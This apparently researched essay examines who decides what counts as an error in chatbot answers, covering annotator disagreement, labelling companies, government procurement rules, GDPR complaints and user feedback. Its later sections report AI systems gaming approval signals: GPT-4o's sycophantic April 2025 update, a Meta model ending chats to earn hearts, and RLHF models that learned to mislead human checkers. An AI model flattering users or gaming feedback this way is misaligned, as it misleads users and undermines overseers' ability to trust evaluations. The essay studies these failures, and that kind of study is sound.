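The test has an obvious weakness. An annotator who never backs down never makes an error, while one who gives way after reading a colleague's explanation may reject a good label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data to find out how much depended on the annotators. In their model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on

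μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i and σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the reading of item j that people share, and δ_ij is annotator i's lasting departure from it. The term β_j is the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the annotator's general habits, and σ_ijt covers passing influences such as tiredness. A majority vote assumes that δ_ij is zero.

Chew and colleagues first counted any departure from the consensus as an error. By that definition, ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error that clear items had, though this is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. They then counted an error only when annotators rejected their own earlier work. With this change, almost all the variation in errors was between annotators rather than between items, and ambiguous items had lower odds of error than clear ones. People apparently found their own readings of an ambiguous sentence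 coherent even when others disagreed.

The annotators also differed consistently in how strictly they judged explanations. According to the fitted model, an annotator one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76% of typical explanations, while one who was one standard deviation more lenient than average would accept about 97%.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth. The evidence for stable differences is good, but that conclusion goes further than their figures support. By their own criterion, individual truths would require the variance between labellers, and between pairs of labeller and judge, to far exceed the variance between items. Those variances were 0.02 and 0.23, against 0.94 for items. The large differences were in the judges' strictness, and a strict judge and a lenient one can have the same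 correct answer in mind. The estimates are also fragile because there were only four annotators. The researchers call such patterns evidence for multiple readings rather than proof, since two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut.

A more direct approach is to have annotators explain their disagreements. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this in *ToxiREX* after three annotators had answered detailed questions about what each of 47 English-language Reddit comments implied. All three had given the same answer for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. Once they had corrected their mistakes and recognised that some different answers were compatible, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining differences were interpretations that the others considered valid. On one question, though, mistakes affected about a fifth of comments. The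 annotators were also judging their own work, and the sample was small and limited to comments they had already agreed contained something toxic.

### Annotation as measurement

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. They argue that a label is a measurement and should be tested like any other. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Annotation teams usually check whether annotators agree, which is evidence only of reliability. If every rater in the ferry case had relied on the old timetable, they would have agreed perfectly on the wrong rating.

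Measuring accuracy properly would start with a definition, for example that an answer must be true on the day the user asked. The guidelines would turn this into steps, such as finding the operator's own page and noting its date. Once raters had labelled the answers, the developer would test the labels by having the same raters repeat some of them weeks later and asking the ferry company to check a sample. Having raters repeat their labels takes little effort but is rarely done. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported whether annotators were consistent with themselves.

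They also separate five causes of bad labels, which need different remedies. A rater who skips an instruction makes an error in the narrow sense and may need training. If the guidelines don't cover fares that changed after training, the instructions are ambiguous and someone must rewrite them. If the saved conversation doesn't show which ferry the user meant, no rater can decide, and the developer needs a better record. Whether a six-euro mistake is "harmful" depends on the rater's values, so the guidelines should define harm more closely. A label can also come from the wrong source, as when a developer pays for human preferences and a rater pastes in a chatbot's choice. Retraining or dismissing raters for disagreeing will not help if the guidelines are unclear.

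### Hard cases

When medical guidance changes, an answer that was right last year can become an error, so the standard needs a date and developers have to update their reference answers. An answer can also be only partly up to date. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline, for 1,709 changes in all. A model judge scored the answers in three ways. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers, was clinically correct in 91.6% and fully incorporated the new guidance in 77.9%. Its error rate was therefore 2%, 8% or 22%, depending on which of these standards is used.

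The strictest of these standards can count harmless omissions as errors along with harmful ones, so it is not simply a better measure of harm. Two clinicians reviewed an unrepresentative sample of 300 answers and found 144 that did not fully incorporate the new guidance. Of those, 61 were clinically incorrect. An omitted detail may make no difference to treatment, or it may be the condition that rules out a drug for a particular patient.

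A true statement can also mislead. In one sample report from Thomson and Reiter's paper, Marc Gasol of the Memphis Grizzlies scored 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points", but Thomas played for the opposing team. A rater who checks only the number finds nothing wrong, but a reader will infer that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Thomson and Reiter classed these as context errors, and all three annotators agreed on only 7 of 19 of them, compared with 124 of 184 wrong numbers. Guidelines that require raters to split an answer into separate claims should also require them to write down what the claims imply together.

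The available evidence may not show whether a disputed historical claim is true or false. American and British witnesses disagreed about who fired first at Lexington in 1775, and historians have not settled it. If a chatbot replies that the British fired first, Liu and colleagues would have a rater mark the claim "unknown" rather than false. Thomson and Reiter, by contrast, counted statements that nobody could check as errors, because in their experience such statements were usually wrong. Under either rule, the chatbot's reply is poor because it hides the dispute. If it said instead that the evidence conflicts, a rater could check that claim and find it true. A developer's policy could require such replies, but someone would then have to decide which disputes are real. Otherwise, any well-organised group could get an established fact treated as an open question.

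A refusal makes no claim about the subject, so it cannot be factually wrong. It does not do what the user asked, and whether it follows the developer's policy depends on the request. The policy may require a model to refuse help with a weapon, but refusing to explain a ferry timetable is a fault. Admitting ignorance is different from refusing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* divides replies to factual questions into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and treats errors as worse than abstentions. On one test, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and o4-mini on 1%. If a developer ranks models by the share of questions they answer correctly, gpt-5-thinking-mini cannot score above 48% on that test, even if every answer it gives is right.

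A scoring rule can take this into account. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with probability p of being right then gains on average by answering only if

p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, and declining to answer scores zero, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points, the threshold is 75%. Setting the penalty means deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and a penalty that suits a question about a ferry fare would be too low for one about a drug dose.

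### One correct label or several

The case for a single label is strongest when the question has one answer. The ferry charges six euros no matter how many raters find the old timetable, so recording their disagreement as a 67% chance of free carriage would preserve a mistake. In the basketball study, when two annotators marked an error and the third did not, the researchers usually found that the third had missed it. Developers also need definite labels to publish an error rate or decide whether to release a model. Some researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed their items were truly ambiguous but still needed one label for each item for the next stage of their work.

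However, a majority vote can discard the right answer. If two raters use the old timetable and one finds the current page, the majority answer will be that carriage is free. A vote can also hide real differences in what people want. Suppose half of a chatbot's users strongly prefer short replies and half strongly prefer detailed ones. A reward model trained on their choices gives both kinds about the same score, as it would if nobody cared about length. Chew and colleagues recommend that developers train and test models on the spread of labels instead of the consensus when annotators differ consistently.

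Whether to settle on one label or keep raters' disagreement should depend mainly on the standard they are applying. For facts and sources, raters should look for better evidence until they can settle on one label, or use "unknown" if they can't. Preferences have no correct answer, so the developer should keep the range of ratings. A policy needs one interpretation at a time, and someone with authority has to choose it.

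A developer should store each rater's label and reason, because nobody can recover the individual judgements from a majority label. Full explanations take a lot of time, however. The VariErr annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of work per sentence pair. At that rate, a developer could realistically use the procedure only for answers that are disputed or could do serious harm.

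## Who decides what counts as an error

The ferry rater's guidelines did not cover fares that had changed since training. The rater could ask a question, but only the developer, or a vendor acting for it, could write the missing rule. Raters, users, governments and others also claim a say in what counts as an error, and some have taken the matter to regulators.

### From published rules to a training score

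Some developers publish general rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. When OpenAI released the Model Spec in May 2024, it said it intended researchers and data labellers to use the document as guidelines for RLHF. General rules don't settle cases like the changed fare, so the developer or its vendor writes more detailed guidelines. These are usually confidential, although Google publishes the guidelines for its search raters.

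Khaleda Khan, a journalist in Canada, spent six months training the chatbot Grok at xAI, which aimed to make it as truth-seeking as possible. According to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, she traced how Grok arrived at its answers and corrected made-up facts, especially about politics, crime and news. Khan could judge that a fact was invented, but xAI decided how much her corrections counted in training.

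The table shows the usual division of authority. Companies differ in the details.

| Step | Who can change the standard | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | The developer's management | Anyone can complain, but the developer need not respond unless a law or contract requires it |
| Guidelines | The developer, or the vendor with the developer's approval | The vendor can ask the developer for a change, and raters usually have to go through the vendor |
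| Rater's label | Nobody, since the rater only interprets the guidelines | The rater can ask a team leader about an unclear case |
| Review | Reviewers can overrule a label, and the developer can overrule reviewers | The rater, if the vendor has a procedure for it |
| Training score | The developer's staff, who choose which labels to use and how much each counts | Raters and users have no route, because they never see the score |

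At the last step, the developer can change the standard without altering a single label. Suppose raters score each answer from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for helpfulness, and staff combine the two scores with a weight w:

training score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × helpfulness

Suppose answer A gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for helpfulness, while answer B gets 0.4 and 0.9. If accuracy has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, A wins by 0.70 to 0.65 when w is 0.5. If staff lower w to 0.3, B wins by 0.75 to 0.62, so training favours the less accurate answer, and the raters would have no way of noticing the change.

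### Inside two labelling companies

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied decisions about labels at two companies that annotated images for clients. They spent several weeks at the companies in 2019, watching and sometimes joining in the work. One company had about 200 data workers in its Buenos Aires office, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of larger labelling companies and staff of a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

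In one Sofia project, annotators outlined the damage in photographs of cars and classified its type and severity. The Spanish client supplied the instructions, example pictures and software. Ali, who briefed the annotators and answered their questions, did not know what the labels were for. When annotators labelled similar damage differently, he called them into the office to work on it together. The company's founder, Eva, said the purpose was "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

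Another client wanted faces sorted by sex, age and ethnicity, and provided seven ethnic categories: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. There was no Middle Eastern category, though almost everyone at the company was from the Middle East. Ali told the researchers that the task was easy and that nobody had asked him about it. Eva said that if annotators were unsure, the company would ask the client and usually follow its answer, because the client's interpretation "is usually the one that makes sense".

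In Buenos Aires, a large local company that was testing several vendors before choosing one asked for a count of the vehicles entering a petrol station and left the classification to the annotators. They began with five types of vehicle, added pick-ups and SUVs as they went along, and wondered whether ambulances needed their own category. Nati, a quality analyst, said they tried to guess "what the client would value the most". Elisabeth, a reviewer, explained that questions normally went from annotator to reviewer to team leader to quality analyst, and then to the client, who had the final say. On an earlier job, she had been certain about her labels until the client rejected them, and she concluded that she had been "wrong all along".

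People at both companies and managers elsewhere defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects. By that definition, an error is a departure from what the client wanted. The researchers interpret this using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification that others then accept as natural. Annotators rarely questioned the categories, and they took doubts to their superiors more often than they discussed them with one another.

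The evidence about procedure is convincing because the researchers saw it in use and people at several levels described it the same way. Why annotators found the labels obvious is less clear. They may have accepted the client's authority, as the researchers argue, but some labels, such as "car door", are obvious anyway. In Sofia, many interviewees spoke too little English to explain themselves fully. The researchers had also chosen companies with traditional hierarchies because decisions would be easier to trace there. Some annotators welcomed clear instructions, and the freedom of the petrol station project had overwhelmed them.

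Miceli and colleagues recommend that clients keep the instructions they gave, and that a dataset's documentation state whose categories it uses and who resolved disagreements. In the ferry case, such a record would show which employee decided that an outdated fare was an error. It would help an outsider challenge the decision, but the rater still could not change the rule.

### Developers, raters and experts

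Developers have a practical case for keeping the final say. A chatbot that serves millions of people needs one consistent standard, or its makers can't train it or compare versions. The developer has the logs, is the only party able to change the model, and can lose customers or be sued over serious mistakes. But a company that evaluates its own system benefits from a lenient standard. Google, for example, published a rate of policy violations for AI Overviews but no rate of false statements. Developers can reply that publishing their rules lets outsiders judge them, but this helps only if they also publish enough of the guidelines and results for someone to check whether they follow the rules. The practical case shows that a developer has to apply a standard, but not that it should write the standard alone.

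Raters apply the guidelines to hundreds of answers and find cases that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. If a rule is unclear, each rater will interpret it differently and the labels will be partly arbitrary. Raters should therefore have a say when the rules change. They disagree among themselves and often judge subjects they have not studied, so they should still work from a shared standard rather than private ones. A vendor could let raters propose amendments, record its reasons for rejecting them, and send unresolved questions to the developer. Raters would also need to feel safe using this procedure, which is difficult for people on short contracts.

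Specialists can see mistakes that lay raters miss, so their verdict should outweigh a layperson's on whether an answer is true. Developers and researchers often treat expert annotations as "gold labels" and mark everyone else against them. Harvey and colleagues point out that these labels are only a stand-in for the truth, which may be unknown or contested. Someone also has to choose the experts, and two equally qualified doctors may give different advice. Experts can still describe the evidence and say where colleagues disagree. But medical training gives them no special authority over whether a small benefit is worth an unpleasant treatment, because that depends on what matters to the patient.

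### Users and the public

Users can argue that an answer exists to serve their purpose. They know that purpose better than anyone else, and they suffer if the answer fails. A user who asked for one sentence and got a page is surely entitled to call that an error. But people who ask a question usually don't know the answer, and they may prefer a flattering reply to a true one. An answer can also harm someone else. Users therefore have a strong claim to judge a reply's length, its tone and whether it serves their purpose, but a much weaker claim to judge its facts.

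Anthropic tested a way to give the wider public some say in what counts as an error. The company trains its models partly through Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers against written principles and its choices replace some of those made by human raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than "opaque choices by crowdworkers". In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers selected statements with broad support, grouped them, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on them, which they compared with a model trained on principles written by Anthropic.

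The two models did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. Public participation therefore did not make the model measurably worse. The experiment is weaker evidence that the public controlled the result, because four of the researchers did the rewriting, and small changes of wording can change what a principle requires. *C3AI* (2025) also notes that nobody had yet studied how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. A public vote for honesty would give the public little control over the model if training on that principle had no effect.

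Critics usually object that such votes amount to majority rule, so a minority may have to live with principles it rejects. A majority also cannot make a false statement true. The public therefore has the strongest claim to decide policies, such as when a chatbot should refuse or how it should treat a political dispute. Even then, the public's decision binds a company only if the company agrees. Anthropic, not the participants, later chose to add a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for Claude 3.

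Jury learning is designed for cases where different groups have lasting disagreements, for instance about whether a comment is insulting. A majority vote already favours whichever groups supplied the most labellers. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, instead have the system's operator state whose judgements should count. They start with data labelled by people from different groups and train a model to predict how each of those people would label a new item. The operator then allots the seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men. In each of many trials, the system fills the seats at random with labellers who fit the description, predicts their scores and takes the average. The verdict is the median of these averages:

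jury score = median over trials of [(sum of the jurors' predicted scores) / (number of jurors)]

Users can also see how the predicted jurors differ. When practitioners composed their own juries in a field evaluation, the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. This suggests that the choice of labellers matters, but it doesn't show that the changed classifications were better. The operator also keeps the power to decide, because whoever allots the jury seats can influence the verdict. The jurors never deliberate or see the item, and they cannot object if the model predicts their opinion wrongly. The method still improves on a majority vote in which nobody notices whose labels were counted, because it makes the operator's choice of jurors visible.

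### Governments as customers

A government can claim authority over errors as a regulator or as a buyer. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July, does so as a buyer, by setting two conditions for the language models that US agencies purchase. The models must be "truth-seeking", which means they must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". They must also show "ideological neutrality", which means they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

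Supporters of such conditions can argue that any customer may specify what it is buying, that agencies need reliable answers to do their work, and that elected officials answer to voters for how they spend public money. Critics can object that the government is itself a party to many political disputes. The order calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and singles it out in the neutrality condition. An official who applies that condition could treat one side's opinion as an error and the other's as the truth. Supporters can answer that the conditions apply only to what the government buys, so a developer remains free to sell a different model to everyone else. But a developer may find it cheaper to change the model for all its customers.

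The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the December memo implementing the order, restates the neutrality condition without the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) said the memo read more like the rules for a high-risk contract. Agencies must ask vendors for a use policy, documentation of the model, help for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for more, such as results from the vendor's own political bias tests. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo does not define an ideological dogma, so much depends on how the agency interprets the vendor's evidence. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

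Vendors have already won changes to a standard AI contract clause drafted by the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies. Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections, some of them to the clause's "unbiased AI principles". The version that took effect on 19 October mostly dropped that term and the ban on building in partisan judgements. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, and they have seven days to report a material change that makes its answers more biased or less truthful.

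The government may still test a model for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. An agency can therefore stop using a model even if the vendor has met the standard of reasonable effort.

The order remains in effect. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials on 20 October 2026 that compliance was mandatory and gave them contract templates they can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

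### People whom an answer describes

A chatbot may describe people who have never used it and so cannot press its thumbs-down button. They can instead turn to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. The Vienna privacy organisation noyb has used these rules in two complaints against OpenAI.

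The first complaint concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it could not. It said it could block answers to certain prompts only by blocking everything about the person.

The second concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. As Fortune (2025) reported, ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, attempted to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. All of this was false, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) notes that the story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. By then OpenAI had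 let ChatGPT search the web for people's names, and it no longer produced the story.

noyb's argument is short. Personal data must be accurate, a statement about a named person is personal data, and the company that produces a false one must therefore correct it. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article written with Per Meyerdierks, questions the second step. On their account, an invented statement's status as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A limerick about Holmen might escape the rule, but a biography with his real home town in it looks factual, so the objection seems weak in his case.

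Another objection, which heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* explains, is that a chatbot can produce a false statement that isn't stored anywhere, in which case there is no record to amend and the developer can only prevent certain answers. noyb replies that the GDPR covers data inside a system as well as data that users see, and that a company can't escape the law by hiding a falsehood or warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The technical objection is reasonable against an order to remove a falsehood from the model, since it would be hard to establish that the falsehood was there or that it had gone. It is much weaker against an order to stop giving Holmen's name and a murder conviction together, which OpenAI achieved in his case with web search.

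No regulator has ruled on either complaint. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the first was not its responsibility alone, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. A later noyb list showed it still pending in January 2026. The Irish commission also took over the Holmen case, which noyb still listed as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing. The commission's September 2026 report on its supervision of AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, has sections on subjects including transparency, children and the right to object, but none on accuracy or correction.

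People can ask OpenAI to remove data about them through a form, though The Decoder noted that this does not solve the underlying problem. They can also sue, but showing that an answer was false may not be enough to win. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes a Chinese student whom a chatbot misinformed about a university campus. The chatbot had promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the student's claim because the promise did not bind the provider, the student had suffered no actual harm, and the provider was not at fault, having warned users and taken precautions. A warning can therefore protect a company from paying damages for an answer that everyone agrees is false, but on noyb's reading of the GDPR, it does not affect the duty to correct.

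Raters can use the GDPR too, but it gives them rights over data about themselves and no say in the guidelines they apply. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* announces five complaints against Scale AI, which runs Outlier.

### When official health bodies disagree

Suppose a 42-year-old woman asks a chatbot when she should start having mammograms, and it replies "At 40." In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel convened by the US government, recommended screening every two years from 40 to 74. Britain's National Health Service invites women every three years from 50 until they turn 71. Earlier screening finds some cancers sooner, but it also leads to more false alarms and to treatment of some tumours that would never have done harm. The two bodies can agree on much of the evidence and still set different ages.

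| Claimant | Likely verdict on "At 40" | What the claimant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Passes if the US recommendation is the reference answer, but fails if policy requires the chatbot to mention disagreement | Change the policy, the guidelines or the model |
| Rater | Depends on the guidelines or, if they don't cover the case, on which official page the rater finds | Ask a team leader |
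| Subject expert | Correct as US advice, but incomplete without the harms of screening and her family history | Write a better reference answer, if the developer asks for one |
| User | Fails if she lives in Britain and expects a routine invitation | Flag the answer |
| Public | Fails if people have voted for balanced answers | Nothing, unless the developer adopts the principle |
| US agency that bought the chatbot | May fail, because the chatbot did not acknowledge contradictory information | Report it to the vendor, and suspend the chatbot if the contract allows |
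| Person described | No verdict, since the answer describes nobody | Seek a correction if the chatbot invents a quotation from a named doctor |

A better reply would give both recommendations, briefly explain why they differ, and ask where she lives and whether breast cancer runs in her family. Most of the claimants could accept this reply, although a user who wanted one number might not. Her country determines which screening programme she can use, but it does not show which body weighed the benefits and harms correctly.

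The developer would still have to decide which bodies count. If it recognised only American ones, the chatbot would hide a real disagreement from American users. If it recognised any association that has doctors as members, a fringe group could make settled advice look disputed. Governments have an interest in this list because they issue health advice as well as buy chatbots. An official might call it an error to mention a foreign body that disagrees with that advice. Specialists can better judge whether a body has reviewed the evidence properly. The developer could let them draw up the list and publish it with their reasons, so that raters and patients can challenge specific decisions.

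## How well users and raters notice errors

Even after a developer has decided which health bodies to treat as authoritative, it may never learn that its chatbot has misquoted one of them unless someone notices the mistake and takes the trouble to report it.

Suppose the ferry chatbot tells 1,000 people that bicycles travel free. Of these, 300 take a bicycle to the quay and have to pay, and three of the 300 go back to the chatbot and press thumbs-down. The other 700 leave the bicycle at home or cancel the trip, and never find out that the answer was wrong. Then

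share of errors reported = share noticed × share of noticed errors that people report = 30% × 1% = 0.3%

Complaints will fall in winter, when fewer people take bicycles on the ferry, even if the chatbot is no more accurate than before. Errors are also easier to notice in some subjects than in others. A programmer sees within seconds that code won't run, but someone who is given the wrong date for a battle may repeat it for years.

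### How often users rate answers

In three studies of usage logs, people very rarely rated a chatbot's replies. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied an assistant that Google's programmers use. Over nine weeks, 372 of them sent about 36,000 messages and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 replies, or 0.6%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese chatbot (0.16%). On Meta AI, users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found hearts on about 0.1% of its messages. The three teams counted different things, so their figures don't show which service's users are most willing to rate.

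Rating an answer takes a second, but it does almost nothing for the user, who still has a task to finish and will see any improvement only in a later version. Satisfied users often leave without giving feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, even counting a simple "thank you".

Users reveal more in their follow-up messages than in their ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect pleasure or annoyance in the programmers' follow-up messages. It found one or the other in about 8% of all messages, with roughly seven annoyed messages for every pleased one. Its labels matched those of two researchers in 75% of a hand-checked sample. Besides the 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues found 10,337 cases of a user repeating nearly the same question and 4,773 of a user rephrasing it.

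These traces are plentiful but hard to interpret. A user may rephrase a question because the first version was badly written, or complain because the model refused a request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines both explanations and describes such feedback as a noisy training signal. Users may also be unhappy with a reply that contains no factual error. The most common fault in Hong and colleagues' collection of unsatisfactory replies was excessive length.

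Hong and colleagues tested whether models can predict users' ratings, which could let developers fill in the ones users don't give. They used 1,000 replies that had pleased users and 1,000 that had not. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 26 ready-made models, recognised 89.1% of the good replies but only 61.5% of the bad ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users supply information a language model cannot find on its own. That is plausible in cases like the ferry, where the user has been to the quay and the model has only the conversation.

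### Who rates, and what they reward

The few people who rate are not a random sample. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a chat warmly. A developer who relies only on hearts will therefore learn little about how well the system handles other topics, such as tax.

The mix of people and conversations behind the ratings can also change unnoticed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion about being followed. Conversations with such replies became more common over the period, but the researchers could not determine why. The users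 may have changed, or they may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Claude may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so that fewer people rated it for those and troubled conversations became a larger share of the rated ones.

In the same study, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation, as did those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that were not true to their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then written that they should have trusted their own intuition. People seem to mark an answer down when they notice the harm, and someone who has just accepted a false belief has not noticed it.

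The evidence is only a correlation. Another AI model classified the conversations, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. But Nam and colleagues note the same problem with their own measure, since programmers may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand and pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

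This weakness in users' ratings contributed to the best-known failure of a ChatGPT update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of it. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For the April update of GPT-4o, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The update also included changes involving memory and more recent data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

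The combined model did well in most of OpenAI's pre-release checks. It scored well on the company's standard test questions, and the small number of people who tried it in A/B tests (live experiments like Google's) seemed to like it. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". They did not name sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the pre-launch checks tested for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

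OpenAI began rolling out the new version of ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

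OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account of 2 May was more cautious, giving an early assessment that several changes, harmless on their own, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift, and in some cases memory made it worse. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

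OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for both training and testing, as Google does with its raters' scores, so the ratings may have misled it twice. OpenAI's A/B tests measure these ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, so a model that has learned to flatter may do well in them.

The testers' impressions were more accurate this time, but one case doesn't show that such impressions are usually right. OpenAI said it would add a sycophancy test, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and block a launch over a behaviour problem even if the A/B results looked good.

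### What happens when a developer trains on hearts

An experiment at Meta gives clearer evidence of how training on users' approval affects a model. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from Meta AI's users.

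| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily trained version therefore began ending conversations the user had not finished, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the milder version. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 9.7% increase amounts to roughly 100 extra hearts per million prompts. Unlike the 28% increase, it could be nearly all chance.

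The reward model also distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. Users gave hearts to factual answers when they perceived those answers as correct.

Other reward signals can limit the damage. *Who's in Charge?* tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on 360 invented conversations that encouraged Claude to take over a user's judgement. Selecting the reply that the reward model scored highest, from up to 32, had little effect on this behaviour. The reward model did not favour such replies, as users appeared to, but it did not correct for that preference either.

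### Wrong answers that convince paid checkers

Raters have advantages over users. They know their job is to find faults, and they have guidelines and usually some time to look things up. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these advantages are enough for raters to notice errors when a model has been rewarded in training for winning people's approval.

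In their reading task, a small language model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 people on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests for it. The researchers used 250 questions for each task and had people judge answers from before and after RLHF without telling them which were which.

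The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model was trained to imitate people who had judged similar arguments, and the other was trained on public votes on chatbots' answers from the website Chatbot Arena.

| | Reading, reward from judges of arguments | Reading, reward from public votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers that people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
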